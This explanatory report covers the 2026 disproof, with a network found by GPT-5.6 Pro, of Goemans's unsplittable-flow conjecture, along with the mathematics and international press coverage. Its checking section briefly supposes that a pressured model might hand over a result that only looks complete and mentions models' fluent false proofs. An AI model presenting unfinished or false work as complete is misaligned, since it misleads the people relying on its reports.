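# How the press and mathematicians reacted when ChatGPT disproved the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture

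## What the conjecture said and how it was disproved

Around the turn of the century, Michel Goemans, a mathematician at MIT, proposed a conjecture about routing goods through a network when every shipment has to stay in one piece. Roughly, it said that any plan that allows shipments to be split can be turned into a plan that keeps them whole, at no extra cost and with only a limited amount of extra traffic on any road. On 22 July 2026 Dmitry Rybin, who had just finished a doctorate in Shenzhen, posted a small network in which the conjecture fails. GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model that he used through ChatGPT, had produced the network. Rybin and the press called Goemans's conjecture the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture.

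A conjecture is a statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Goemans's conjecture covered every possible network, so a single network that violates it, called a counterexample, disproves it. ChatGPT's counterexample has seven points and nine links, and a patient reader can check it by hand in a few minutes with nothing harder than addition and multiplication.

### Routing whole shipments

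In *AI Enables Researchers to Tackle More Complex and Important Problems*, an interview with HSE University in Moscow, where he had studied, Rybin described the problem in terms of deliveries. Goods have to reach several destinations without clogging the roads. A computer can plan this fairly easily if it can split shipments along the way, but real cargo often has to travel whole.

Suppose a depot must send 10 tonnes of goods to a shop, and it can use a toll road that costs 3 per tonne, a free lane, or both. If the goods are gravel, the depot can send 6 tonnes by the toll road and 4 by the lane, and pay 18. If the goods are a single 10-tonne machine, the depot has to pick one road. Sending the machine by the toll road costs 30 and puts 4 tonnes more on that road than the gravel plan did. Sending it by the lane is free but puts 6 tonnes more on the lane than the gravel plan did.

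A planner who worked everything out for gravel and then has to ship machines may find that some road carries more than planned and that the bill goes up. With a single shop, neither problem is serious. No road gains more than the weight of the one shipment, and using the cheaper road never costs more than splitting the load between roads did. The problem becomes hard when several shops wait for shipments that compete for the same roads.

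The mathematical version replaces the road map with points (vertices) and one-way links between them (arcs). One vertex is the source, which represents the depot, and some of the others are terminals, which represent the shops. Each terminal has a demand, the amount it must receive. A fractional flow is a routing plan that may divide each demand among several paths, while an unsplittable flow sends each demand along a single path. The load on an arc is the total amount a plan sends over it. Every arc also has a price per unit, which may be zero but not negative.

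Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*, write this down as follows. A fractional flow gives each path $p$ to terminal $t_i$ an amount $f_{i,p} \ge 0$, and the amounts for one terminal add up to its demand:

$$\sum_p f_{i,p} = d_i.$$

The load $x_a$ on arc $a$ is the total amount carried by paths that run through $a$. If each unit on arc $a$ costs $l_a$, the whole plan costs $\sum_a l_a x_a$. An unsplittable flow is the special case in which a single path carries all of $d_i$ for each terminal.

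Computers can solve the fractional version quickly even for large networks, because it is a linear program, a type of problem with fast standard methods. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans (1999) point out in *On the Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Problem* that keeping shipments whole makes the problem hard even with just two parallel arcs. If each arc has room for exactly half the total demand, deciding whether the shipments fit means deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every list.

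Adding costs does not make the routing problem easier. Skutella (2002) showed in *Approximating the single source unsplittable min-cost flow problem* that packing a knapsack as profitably as possible is a special case of the problem with costs. In his construction, one free arc has the same capacity as the knapsack, and each item left off it takes its own paid direct arc. Rybin's network also combines free arcs that several shipments compete for with paid arcs that bypass them.

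### What Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved

Because exact answers are so hard to compute, researchers also study a relaxed version of the problem. They start from a fractional flow and ask how much more each arc must be allowed to carry so that every shipment can be sent whole.

Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Goemans found the answer. Dinitz and colleagues presented it at FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in 1998, and the full paper came out in the journal *Combinatorica* the following year. Write $D$ for the largest single demand. They proved that for every fractional flow, with loads $x_a$, there is an unsplittable flow whose loads $y_a$ satisfy

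$$y_a \le x_a + D \quad \text{for every arc } a.$$

In the depot example, if the heaviest machine weighs 15 tonnes, all the machines can be sent whole without any road carrying more than 15 tonnes above plan, no matter how many shops there are or how the roads connect. This is a strong guarantee because a busy road may lie on the way to hundreds of shops, and a careless conversion could add extra weight for each of them.

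Their proof is a procedure that moves each terminal backwards to the source, one arc at a time. It moves a terminal whenever an arc into the terminal's current position carries at least as much flow as the terminal's demand, and then subtracts that demand from the arc's flow. When no terminal can move, the procedure shifts flow around a cycle, reducing it on some arcs and increasing it on others, until an arc is empty or carries exactly one terminal's demand. The moves can then resume. Once every terminal has reached the source, each terminal's route in reverse is the path for its shipment.

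The extra load is limited because the procedure adds flow only to arcs beyond which the network no longer branches. While the network still branches beyond an arc, the arc's flow never rises, so the demands that have moved across it fit within its original load. Once the branching ends, at most one more terminal moves across the arc. The final load therefore exceeds the original by less than one demand, and so by less than $D$ (the published theorem states this slightly sharper bound).

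Dinitz and colleagues also showed that no smaller allowance works in general. In their example, four small terminals demand 3/4 of a unit each, and a fifth terminal demands 1 unit. Four arcs leave the source, each with room for 1 unit, and each small terminal's only route uses a different arc. If the fifth demand can be divided, a quarter of it goes on each arc and everything fits exactly. If it can't, one arc has to carry 1.75 units. The excess is then 0.75, and the largest demand is 1. With a hundred arcs and a hundred small terminals that demand 0.99 each, the excess is 0.99, and larger versions bring it closer to the full allowance of 1.

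The procedure ignores prices, and Skutella built a network that shows how expensive its result can be. All but two of the arcs are free, and the fractional flow costs almost nothing because it barely uses those two. The procedure still sends a whole shipment over an arc that costs 1, so the resulting flow can cost more than the original by an arbitrarily large factor. This shows a defect only in that procedure, since the same network might still have a cheaper unsplittable flow within the allowance.

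### What Goemans conjectured

Goemans conjectured that a cheap one always exists. For every fractional flow and every choice of prices, there should be an unsplittable flow that satisfies both conditions at once:

$$y_a \le x_a + D \ \text{ for every arc } a, \qquad \sum_a l_a y_a \le \sum_a l_a x_a.$$

Each condition can be met by itself. The 1999 theorem guarantees a routing that meets the load condition, and sending every shipment along its cheapest path, regardless of traffic, meets the cost condition. The conjecture said that a single routing could always meet both. If it had been true, a planner could have priced a job as if the goods were gravel and been sure of keeping to that price with machines, as long as each road could take an extra $D$.

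Some specialists, including Swamy, Traub and colleagues in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted Error-Bounded Variants* (2025), state a stronger version of the conjecture, in which a fast algorithm can also find the routing. A network in which no such routing exists disproves both versions.

Suppose the loads of the fractional flow are a weighted average of the loads of several unsplittable flows, all within the allowance. Cost is load times price, so the fractional cost is the same weighted average of their costs. At least one of them must then cost no more than the fractional flow, and the conjecture holds in that case. Traub, Vargas Koch and Zenklusen (2023) note in *Single-Source Unsplittable Flows in Planar Graphs* that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that such an average always exists. Disproving it therefore requires a fractional flow whose loads are not a weighted average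 of the loads of unsplittable flows within the allowance.

Traub and colleagues called the conjecture intriguing and thought that even proving it with a fixed multiple of $D$ in place of $D$ would probably be a breakthrough. In October 2025, Swamy and colleagues still described the conjecture as famous and progress on it as limited, with proofs only for restricted kinds of demands and networks.

The conjecture was slightly younger than reported in headlines. Ge and colleagues trace the attribution to a 2009 paper by Salazar and Skutella, who credit a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000, twenty-six and a half years before July 2026. Traub and colleagues also write that Goemans made the conjecture shortly after the theorem. Rybin gave its age as "~30 years" in his announcement and 27 in the HSE interview, where he counted from the 1999 paper. "About 30 years" fits the underlying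 problem better than the conjecture, since Jon Kleinberg introduced single-source unsplittable flow in 1996.

The longer name, "Dinitz–Garg–Goemans", could cause a more serious confusion by suggesting that the theorem about loads, which the three proved together, has also been disproved. That theorem still holds, so an unsplittable flow within the allowance $D$ always exists, including in Rybin's network. Only the conjecture that such a flow always exists at no extra cost has been disproved. The specialists credit that conjecture to Goemans alone, although Rybin attributed it to all three in the HSE interview.

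### The seven-vertex network

In Rybin's network, goods travel from the source $s$ to one of the terminals $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, passing through up to three junctions, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The demands are 15, 10 and 15, so the allowance $D$ is 15. The arcs run from $s$ to $t_1$, $t_2$ and $u$; from $u$ to $v$ and $t_3$; from $v$ to $t_1$ and $w$; and from $w$ to $t_2$ and $t_3$.

Exactly two paths lead from the source to each terminal. One includes an arc with a cost, and the other uses only free arcs.

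| Terminal | Demand | Paid path | Free path | Fractional flow: paid / free | Cost if the whole demand pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 15 | s → t₁ | s → u → v → t₁ | 10 / 5 | 15 × 2 = 30 |
| $t_2$ | 10 | s → t₂ | s → u → v → w → t₂ | 6 / 4 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| $t_3$ | 15 | s → u → t₃ | s → u → v → w → t₃ | 10 / 5 | 15 × 2 = 30 |

The fractional flow sends 10, 6 and 10 units over the paid arcs to $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, respectively. These arcs cost 2, 3 and 2 per unit, so the flow costs 20 + 18 + 20 = 58. Terminal $t_2$ on its own corresponds to the depot with the toll road and the country lane.

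All three free paths use the arcs s → u and u → v, and two of them continue over v → w. The paid path to $t_3$ also begins with s → u, so that arc carries all of $t_3$'s demand whichever path its shipment takes. One of the three overloads depends on this. The loads of the fractional flow on all nine arcs, listed below, agree with those in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which checks the whole argument with the proof assistant Isabelle.

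| Arc | Price per unit | Fractional load | Limit (load + 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s → t₁ | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| s → t₂ | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| s → u | 0 | 5 + 4 + 15 = 24 | 39 |
| u → v | 0 | 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 | 29 |
| u → t₃ | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| v → t₁ | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| v → w | 0 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 24 |
| w → t₂ | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| w → t₃ | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Six of these arcs lead straight into a terminal. Each carries at most that terminal's shipment, which is no more than 15, so none can exceed its limit. Only the shared arcs s → u, u → v and v → w can overload.

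Now each shipment must travel whole. Sending all three by their free paths would cost nothing, but it would overload every shared arc. The next case is the one where exactly two shipments take their free paths.

- If $t_1$ and $t_2$ go free, the arc s → u carries their 15 and 10 units, plus the 15 units for $t_3$ that cross it in any case. That makes 40, and the limit is 39.
- If $t_1$ and $t_3$ go free, the arc u → v carries 15 + 15 = 30, and the limit is 29.
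- If $t_2$ and $t_3$ go free, the arc v → w carries 10 + 15 = 25, and the limit is 24.

Every pair fails by one unit, each on a different arc. At most one shipment can therefore travel free, and at least two must cost 30 each. The cheapest permitted routing costs 60, which is more than the fractional flow's cost of 58, so Goemans's conjecture is false.

With two choices for each of three shipments, there are only eight unsplittable flows, and the table lists them all. Loads above the limit are in bold.

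| Path to t₁ | Path to t₂ | Path to t₃ | s → u (limit 39) | u → v (limit 29) | v → w (limit 24) | Cost | Within the allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid | paid | paid | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | yes |
| free | paid | paid | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | yes |
| paid | free | paid | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| paid | paid | free | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | yes |
| free | free | paid | **40** | 25 | 10 | 30 | no |
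| free | paid | free | 30 | **30** | 15 | 30 | no |
| paid | free | free | 25 | 25 | **25** | 30 | no |
| free | free | free | **40** | **40** | **25** | 0 | no |

Four of the eight routings respect the limits, so the 1999 theorem holds here. Only the other four cost less than 58, so no routing meets both conditions.

The averages from the previous section explain where the gap of 2 comes from. In the fractional flow a third of the goods for $t_1$ travel free (5 of 15), two fifths of those for $t_2$ (4 of 10) and a third of those for $t_3$ (5 of 15). Ge and colleagues add up these shares:

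$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{5} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{16}{15}.$$

The fractional routing sends 16/15 of a shipment for free, slightly more than one whole shipment. A permitted routing sends at most one shipment for free, so no mixture of permitted routings can reach 16/15. Each shipment that isn't free costs 30, so the fractional routing costs $30 \times (3 - \tfrac{16}{15}) = 58$, while the best permitted routing costs $30 \times (3 - 1) = 60$. The difference of 2 is the cost of the extra fifteenth of a shipment that the fractional routing sends for free.

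The cost rises only from 58 to 60, about 3.4 per cent, but Goemans had conjectured that it need not rise at all. The counterexample also fails if the allowance is slightly larger. Raising it from 15 to 16 changes the limits on the shared arcs to 40, 30 and 25, and all three routings with two free shipments then fit exactly, at a cost of 30. The example therefore refutes the conjecture with its exact allowance of $D$, but by itself it has no bearing on versions with a noticeably larger one.

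### Rybin and his announcement

Rybin writes on his web page that he was born in the small manufacturing city of Nizhny Tagil and moved to Moscow at 17 to study pure mathematics at HSE. He won a Grand First Prize at the IMC, a university-level mathematics olympiad, in 2019 and finished his bachelor's degree in 2021. He then did a doctorate in Shenzhen with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, studying machine learning for combinatorial optimization, the field that includes the unsplittable flow problem he later settled. Before that result, he had used reinforcement learning to find faster algorithms for certain matrix multiplications and had worked on the design of South Korea's 5G network.

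Rybin told HSE University that he first came across the conjecture in 2020, in his fourth year there, and immediately wanted to prove or disprove it. He returned to it occasionally, both alone and with o1 and o3, two earlier OpenAI models. By the summer of 2026 he had his doctorate and a company. Nikitas (2026), in *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* ("ChatGPT brought down a 30-year-old mathematical conjecture"), an article for HuffPost Greece, names him as a co-founder of the AI firm Autokernel. Rybin described his start-up to HSE as a 100-million-dollar venture to discover new algorithms with AI.

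He announced the result on X rather than in a paper, and Zucker reproduces the post in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, an essay from the following day. The post opens with the words "Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture is false" and the round figure of 30 years. It then shows a picture of the network and gives the two decisive numbers, the fractional cost of 58 and the minimum cost of 60 for any unsplittable flow with a "capacity violation" of at most 15. "Capacity violation" is another name for the allowance, since if each arc has just enough capacity for its fractional load, anything above that load is a violation. The post ends with a link to the chat, so anyone who doubted the result could read the exchange and check the calculations. GPT-5.6 Pro had found the network in that chat after four short prompts and more than five hours of computation.

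## How the news was reported in different countries

Rybin's post became news in Russia within a day, in Greece within two and in Hungary within four. The writers agreed on most of the facts, probably because they all relied, directly or indirectly, on the same short post and public chat. They differed mainly in whom they put in the headline and how much of the mathematics they explained.

### From the post to the end of July

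Readers of science news had already seen two similar stories that month. On 10 July, OpenAI announced that another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that dates from 1973. Howlett (2026) reported the proof in *Scientific American* on 14 July, in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Three days later, the Russian business broadcaster Business FM ran a very similar headline on its site BFM.ru, *ChatGPT за час доказал математическую гипотезу 50-летней давности* ("ChatGPT proved a 50-year-old mathematical conjecture in an hour").

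On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a much more famous problem, is false. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found the counterexample while Alpöge watched the World Cup final. Roytburg (2026) covered the announcement for *Fortune* the next day in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The phrase quoted in her title comes from Akhil Mathew, the Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge.

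Rybin posted his network on Wednesday 22 July. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, gives the date as 23 July, which may only reflect a different time zone. On Thursday the Moscow newspaper Vechernyaya Moskva published *Российский математик опроверг существовавшую 30 лет гипотезу благодаря ChatGPT* (2026), and the Russian news site Life.ru published *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* (2026) in the early evening. HuffPost Greece ran Nikitas's article late on Friday. On Sunday evening Gábor Hajdú covered the result for PCW Plus, the site of the Hungarian *PC World*, in *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést* (2026).

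| Date | Outlet | Headline in English | Who disproves the conjecture in the headline | Description of Rybin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Life.ru | Mathematician from Nizhny Tagil disproves 30-year-old conjecture with ChatGPT | The mathematician, with ChatGPT | Graduate of HSE's mathematics faculty |
| 23 July | Vechernyaya Moskva | Russian mathematician disproves conjecture that stood for 30 years thanks to ChatGPT | The mathematician, thanks to ChatGPT | Mathematician from Nizhny Tagil |
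| 24 July | HuffPost Greece | ChatGPT brought down a 30-year-old mathematical conjecture | ChatGPT | Co-founder of the AI firm Autokernel |
| 26 July | PCW Plus | ChatGPT may have disproved a nearly 30-year-old mathematical conjecture | ChatGPT | AI researcher |

All four headlines include the word ChatGPT and the conjecture's age, given as 30 or nearly 30 years. None includes the conjecture's name, which would have meant nothing to most readers. In the two Russian headlines a mathematician disproves the conjecture, while in the Greek and Hungarian ones the chatbot does.

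Another story competed for attention almost immediately. On 30 July, an X user named Philip Marathon announced that the Maxwell conjecture was also false, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which describes the conjecture as 153 years old.

### Russia

Vechernyaya Moskva took its story from Mash, a Telegram news channel. The newspaper opened by reporting that a mathematician from Nizhny Tagil had, thanks to a correspondence with ChatGPT, disproved a conjecture that scientists had struggled with for almost three decades.

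Life.ru stayed closer to the original. It described the published chat, gave the two costs, 58 and 60, and explained why they disprove the conjecture. It briefly and correctly described the conjecture as a question about turning an ideal scheme into real, indivisible routes, and included the conditions on both cost and load.

Life.ru reported that the problem became known from HSE's register of diplomas, which makes little sense because specialists had discussed Goemans's conjecture in print since at least 2009. Most likely, the site used the register to confirm Rybin's degree and an editing error garbled the sentence. The editors made the article's illustration with ChatGPT and labelled it as such.

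Both Russian outlets emphasized Rybin's home town, Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, though by July 2026 his link with it was mostly biographical. He told HSE University that he had spent his last school years at a lyceum of the Ural Federal University, and he had lived in China since 2021. Life.ru was more careful in its text than in its headline, writing only that he is "connected with" the city. Still, because of that connection, it listed the article among its news from the Sverdlovsk region, which includes Nizhny Tagil.

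Interest in Rybin's schooling continued after July. By late August HSE had published its interview with him, in which he mentions scoring the maximum of 300 points across three national school-leaving exams and staying at the mathematics faculty until midnight for the last seminars of the day. The interview is the longest Russian account of the story, and about half of it covers his education, his life in China and his plans.

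Other Russian writers who covered AI and mathematics that week wrote about different results. On 24 July the information-security site SecurityLab published Antipov (2026), *В математике начинается новая эпоха* ("A new era begins in mathematics"). The rest of the headline describes decades-old conjectures collapsing one after another. Antipov's main example is a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model had disproved it in May. Antipov also describes how, about a week after that disproof, mathematicians used the idea behind it to refute a conjecture about sums and products of real numbers.

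The text is much calmer than the headline. Antipov writes that mathematicians still obtain most new results on their own, and that specialists had to check the model's long argument, shorten it and prepare it for publication. He also notes that the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture showed that Erdős's estimate was wrong, but mathematicians still do not know how fast the maximum number of unit distances grows. A similar point would have improved the coverage of Rybin's network, which does not by itself settle what allowance would be large enough in Goemans's conjecture.

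*Troitsky Variant*, a newspaper produced by scientists and science journalists, started a column on AI on 28 July. In *Матчасть*, Ilya Belykh (2026), a specialist in AI safety, promises a dry digest of published work, with facts from primary sources to counter hype. The title of his first instalment mentions the Erdős and Jacobian conjectures but not Goemans's, which fairly reflects how well known the three problems were among mathematicians. Life.ru had almost the opposite priorities, giving more weight to a local name.

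### Greece and Hungary

Rybin had no connection with Greece, and HuffPost Greece presented the story as one about ChatGPT. It ran the article in its technology and science section, "22nd Century", with a single tag, "ChatGPT". According to the line under the headline, the development rekindles the debate about the role of AI in mathematical research. Nikitas introduces Rybin only in the second paragraph, as the person who made the counterexample public, and links to his profile.

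Nikitas opens by calling the conjecture one of the oldest open problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. This is wrong, as the conjecture was young by the standards of pure mathematics. The cycle double cover conjecture, the subject of the month's other ChatGPT story, is also a problem in graph theory. It dates from 1973 and had been open for about twice as long when OpenAI announced its proof two weeks earlier.

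He also writes that Rybin, by his own account, had spent many weeks on the problem before deciding to use ChatGPT. This is useful context that readers could easily miss from a headline about four prompts. This order of events is too simple, though, because Rybin had already tried the problem with earlier OpenAI models.

HuffPost Greece puts an automatically generated summary above its article, with a warning that such summaries may contain errors. The summary attributes the result to a "short" period of autonomous work, which it then gives as five and a half hours. It also says that many experts expect AI tools to become indispensable to mathematicians, without naming any of them.

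Hajdú's article for PCW Plus is only four paragraphs long but has the best explanation of the mathematics in the July coverage. He describes the conjecture in terms of deliveries, with both of its conditions, and gives the size of the network and the two costs. He also says that the 1999 theorem is a separate, proved result and that only the related claim about costs had remained open.

Hajdú makes one slip when explaining why a single counterexample is enough, writing that the conjecture ruled out an undivided solution ever being more expensive. Taken literally, that is far too strong. One permitted routing in Rybin's network costs 90, but that routing alone would not have disproved the conjecture. Hajdú had stated the conjecture correctly a few sentences earlier ("there should be a solution"), so the slip probably misled few readers.

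He was also the most cautious of the four, as the "may have" in his headline suggests, and he reported Rybin's view that the result would not make mathematicians unnecessary any time soon.

### Australia

Popular writers in Australia also covered AI's mathematical results that month, but they wrote about the other two results rather than the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans disproof. The broadcaster and mathematics populariser Adam Spencer covered the cycle double cover proof in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!*, which presents the conjecture as a problem about buses. A city council wants every bus route to be a loop and every street to be on exactly two routes. The conjecture says that this is possible in any city where no single street is the only connection between two parts of the network.

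Spencer also gives readers some idea of why the proof works. Every street is painted with two of eight colours so that, at each intersection, every colour is either absent or appears on exactly two streets. The streets of any one colour therefore form loops, and since each street has two colours, it lies on exactly two loops. None of the July articles on Rybin's network gave a similar explanation of why no two shipments can travel free at the same time, although that argument needs only three additions.

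Spencer also wrote about a local figure, George Szekeres, the Hungarian-born mathematician at the University of New South Wales who posed the conjecture in 1973. Spencer calls him a legend of Australian mathematics. Szekeres gave Australian editors and readers a reason to care about a conjecture that few of them had heard of, as the person who settled it did in Russia.

The other Australian piece, by the Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee, concerns the Jacobian conjecture. The Conversation published it first, and Monash Lens then republished it as *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026). Lee argues that Alpöge's counterexample differs from most earlier AI results because it is so simple. In her view, the difficulty seems to have been finding a good way through an enormous space of candidates rather than producing a long proof. Her description would also have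 suited Rybin's network, which is a small object in a large space of candidates, but neither Lee nor Spencer mentions the network.

### Four prompts and 58 words

Apart from the result itself, the reports most stressed how little Rybin had typed. Nikitas counted four prompts with fewer than 60 words in total, and Hajdú gave the exact figure of 58 English words. Life.ru described a few short requests and said in its opening lines that Rybin had asked the model several times not to stop searching. Zucker took the title of his essay from the prompts.

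Rybin told HSE that the news about the conjecture spread on social media along with his "rather absurd conversation" with the model, in which he kept insisting that it should make a breakthrough.

The press already had a standard way to tell this kind of story. A week before Rybin's post, Howlett had written that getting the cycle double cover proof only took telling the AI not to give up, and the line under his headline recommended telling a model to believe in itself. The joke had some basis, because OpenAI's prompt did instruct the model to assume that a proof existed and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. But the prompt, as Spencer describes it, was two pages long and also told the model to run up to 64 subagents in parallel on different approaches, to have some of them look for errors, and not to search the internet for earlier attempts.

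The length of a prompt indicates little about the work behind a result. OpenAI wrote two pages of detailed instructions and its model finished in under an hour, while Rybin wrote 58 words and his took about five and a half hours. The word count also leaves out the years in which Rybin had come back to the problem and learned that it might be worth another attempt. Hajdú gave the fairest of the short accounts, writing that Rybin did not guide the model through a mathematical derivation but asked for a counterexample and, on seeing partial results, told it three times to keep looking.

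The story also became more dramatic as it was retold. Life.ru reported on 23 July that the model could not produce a full solution at first. HSE later interviewed Rybin, and the interviewer, summarising media reports, said the model had at first "refused", then "agreed" to take on the problem and "soon" produced a solution. Rybin did not correct this version, though he mentioned the five hours of reasoning in his reply.

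### The age of the conjecture, the theorem and the traffic jams

Calling the conjecture 30 years old was the most common inaccuracy in the coverage, and one of the least important. The conjecture was about twenty-six and a half years old, so Hajdú's "nearly 30" and *Vechernyaya Moskva*'s "almost three decades" are defensible, but a flat 30 adds more than three years. Headline writers also rounded the ages of other problems. *Fortune* called the Jacobian conjecture century-old, although it was 87 years old counting from its general form in 1939, or 142 counting from a two-dimensional version in 1884.

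Neither Life.ru nor PCW Plus made the more serious mistake of reporting that the 1999 theorem had been disproved. Life.ru never mentions the theorem, so it avoids confusing it with the conjecture, but its readers also don't learn that the theorem still limits how much whole shipments can overload a road. They could easily conclude that there is no longer any limit. Hajdú's article gives readers enough information to avoid that conclusion.

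Rybin told HSE that the theorem shows the extra load is "only slightly greater" when shipments travel whole. This simplifies the result, because the theorem allows an increase as large as the biggest shipment, which is slight only where many shipments share a road. In his own network, the fractional flow puts 9 units on the arc from $v$ to $w$, and the allowance lets that rise to 24, well over double.

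Life.ru noted that people use flow models like the one in the conjecture to analyse transport, logistics and computer networks, but told its readers that the discovery offers no ready-made way to get rid of traffic jams. The caveat was worth including because routing goods is a natural way to explain the conjecture, and readers might therefore expect the result to improve actual deliveries. It was also correct, since Rybin's network is an example of something that cannot be done and does not give anyone a cheaper route or a faster method of finding one.

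Life.ru was less convincing on the practical significance. It wrote that designers of algorithms will now have to take into account that moving from an ideal calculation to real routes sometimes inevitably brings extra cost or extra load. It was right to present these as alternatives, since the cost in Rybin's network is only 30 if one shared road is allowed to exceed its limit by a single unit. But it is doubtful that designers have to consider this only now. Nobody had proved the conjecture, so a careful designer could not have relied on it before July, and Dinitz and colleagues had already shown in the 1990s that some extra load is unavoidable in general. The change in July was that designers could stop hoping for a proof of the full guarantee.

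Rybin claimed more when HSE asked whether the counterexample was really so significant. He said it was, both for mathematics and for practical applications such as logistics and the management of internet traffic, but he gave no example of a system that would work differently because of it. He also predicted that the result would renew interest in the problem and lead to further advances. Any practical consequences will have to come from those advances. Life.ru's sentence about traffic jams, written a month earlier by a general news site, is a better guide to the immediate practical value than the discoverer's own answer.

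### The Jacobian conjecture in the same week

Rybin announced his news two days after Alpöge, and some writers treated the two as one story. Each man announced on X, in a few informal words, that a well-known conjecture is false, credited an AI model, and gave a counterexample small enough to fit in the post.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials that move the points of a space around. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches or squeezes the space near each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can undo the first and return every point to its starting position. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reproduces Alpöge's post with the function that breaks the rule. It sends a point $(x, y, z)$ to the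 point with these three coordinates:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

According to Lee, its determinant is $-2$ everywhere. Yet the function sends both $(1, -1, 5)$ and $(0, 2, -16)$ to $(0, 2, 0)$, as anyone can confirm by putting in the numbers. It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send $(0, 2, 0)$ back to both points. Confirming that the determinant is constant takes some calculus and patience, so this counterexample is slightly harder to check than Rybin's, but a student could check either. The conjecture fails in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

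The Jacobian conjecture was better known than Goemans's conjecture. Stephen Smale, a Fields medalist, had put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and several prominent mathematicians had published incorrect proofs of it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London thought it was probably the biggest conjecture that AI had yet played a significant role in settling. Goemans's conjecture was famous among people who work on network flows but little known outside that field. Readers who saw the two side by side, each described as a decades-old problem that AI had solved, could not tell that they differed in this way.

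Zucker's essay of 23 July begins with the Jacobian conjecture, its place on Smale's list and the many mathematicians who had failed to settle it. He then turns to Rybin's post, where the chat fascinates him. The public chat probably explains much of the attention that Rybin received. When Lee wrote her article, nobody outside Anthropic knew how Alpöge had prompted Fable or what its output had looked like, whereas anyone could read Rybin's whole exchange through his link. Journalists could therefore use his result to show readers how a chatbot settles an open problem, which they could not yet do with the more important Jacobian result.

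In The Algorithmic Bridge's monthly round-up, Rybin's result is only one item in a list of posts on X, between the Jacobian and Maxwell conjectures, with the conjecture's age of 30 years in brackets. Just before the list, the newsletter cites the Fields medallist Terence Tao, who considered it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the Jacobian counterexample by brute force. The newsletter concludes that AI is entering superhuman territory in mathematics. Tao's remark was about Alpöge's function and does not apply to a network with seven vertices, nine arcs and small whole numbers, which is a very different thing to search for.

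Coverage of the Jacobian counterexample also quoted many more outside mathematicians. By the time of the *Smithsonian* article, several independent mathematicians had verified the counterexample. The magazine included praise from Saha, Mathew's wish for an explanation of why the conjecture fails, and the view of Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University that a single counterexample was a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been. Howlett had likewise quoted Noga Alon of Princeton on the cycle double cover proof. Life.ru and PCW Plus quoted no mathematician other than Rybin. They could have asked others, since Rybin told HSE that many colleagues who work on flows, including researchers at MIT, emailed him after the news came out. Without an outside assessment, Hajdú could only advise readers to wait until independent mathematicians had examined the network.

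## Whether the result was checked

Hajdú's advice to wait made sense for a reporter who had a post, a chat log and no outside mathematician to ask. Between late July and November, researchers checked the seven-vertex network by hand, with a purpose-built program and with a proof assistant. Every check confirmed Rybin's post, and the network does disprove Goemans's conjecture.

### The case for caution in July

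Life.ru ended its article by warning that the result existed only as a public counterexample and a chat. It said that direct calculation could apparently confirm the result, but that it had not yet gone through full peer review or formal verification. PCW Plus used "may have" in its headline and "possible counterexample" in the line below, and Hajdú pointed out that no peer-reviewed paper had appeared. In an article for DataCamp, a company that teaches data science online, the writer called the result a claim and not yet a theorem, and reported being unable to rebuild the graph from a primary source. However, Life.ru's own headline and the headline of Nikitas's article both presented the disproof as fact.

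The counterexample's small size was a better reason for doubt than the lack of a paper. It had only seven vertices, and specialists had worked on the conjecture for a quarter of a century, so one would expect somebody to have found it already. A newcomer who finds such a small counterexample to a long-studied conjecture has usually misread the conjecture.

Language models had also produced many fluent but false proofs by then. In the last prompt, Rybin wrote "enough of partial results" and told the model to finish with a complete counterexample. A model can easily respond to such an order with something that only looks complete.

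The chat also gave readers a more specific reason to doubt the final answer. According to Ge and colleagues, the model first designed small pieces of network, each meant to make a few chosen paths conflict, and then joined them together. Several of these constructions seemed to work, but joining the pieces created extra paths from the source to the terminals through parts of different pieces, and the constructions failed once the model took those paths into account. The final answer might have had the same flaw, and one overlooked low-cost path could be enough to invalidate it.

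Each forbidden pair of free shipments overloads an arc by only one unit, so one wrong number in the picture or a slightly different definition of the allowance could have invalidated the example.

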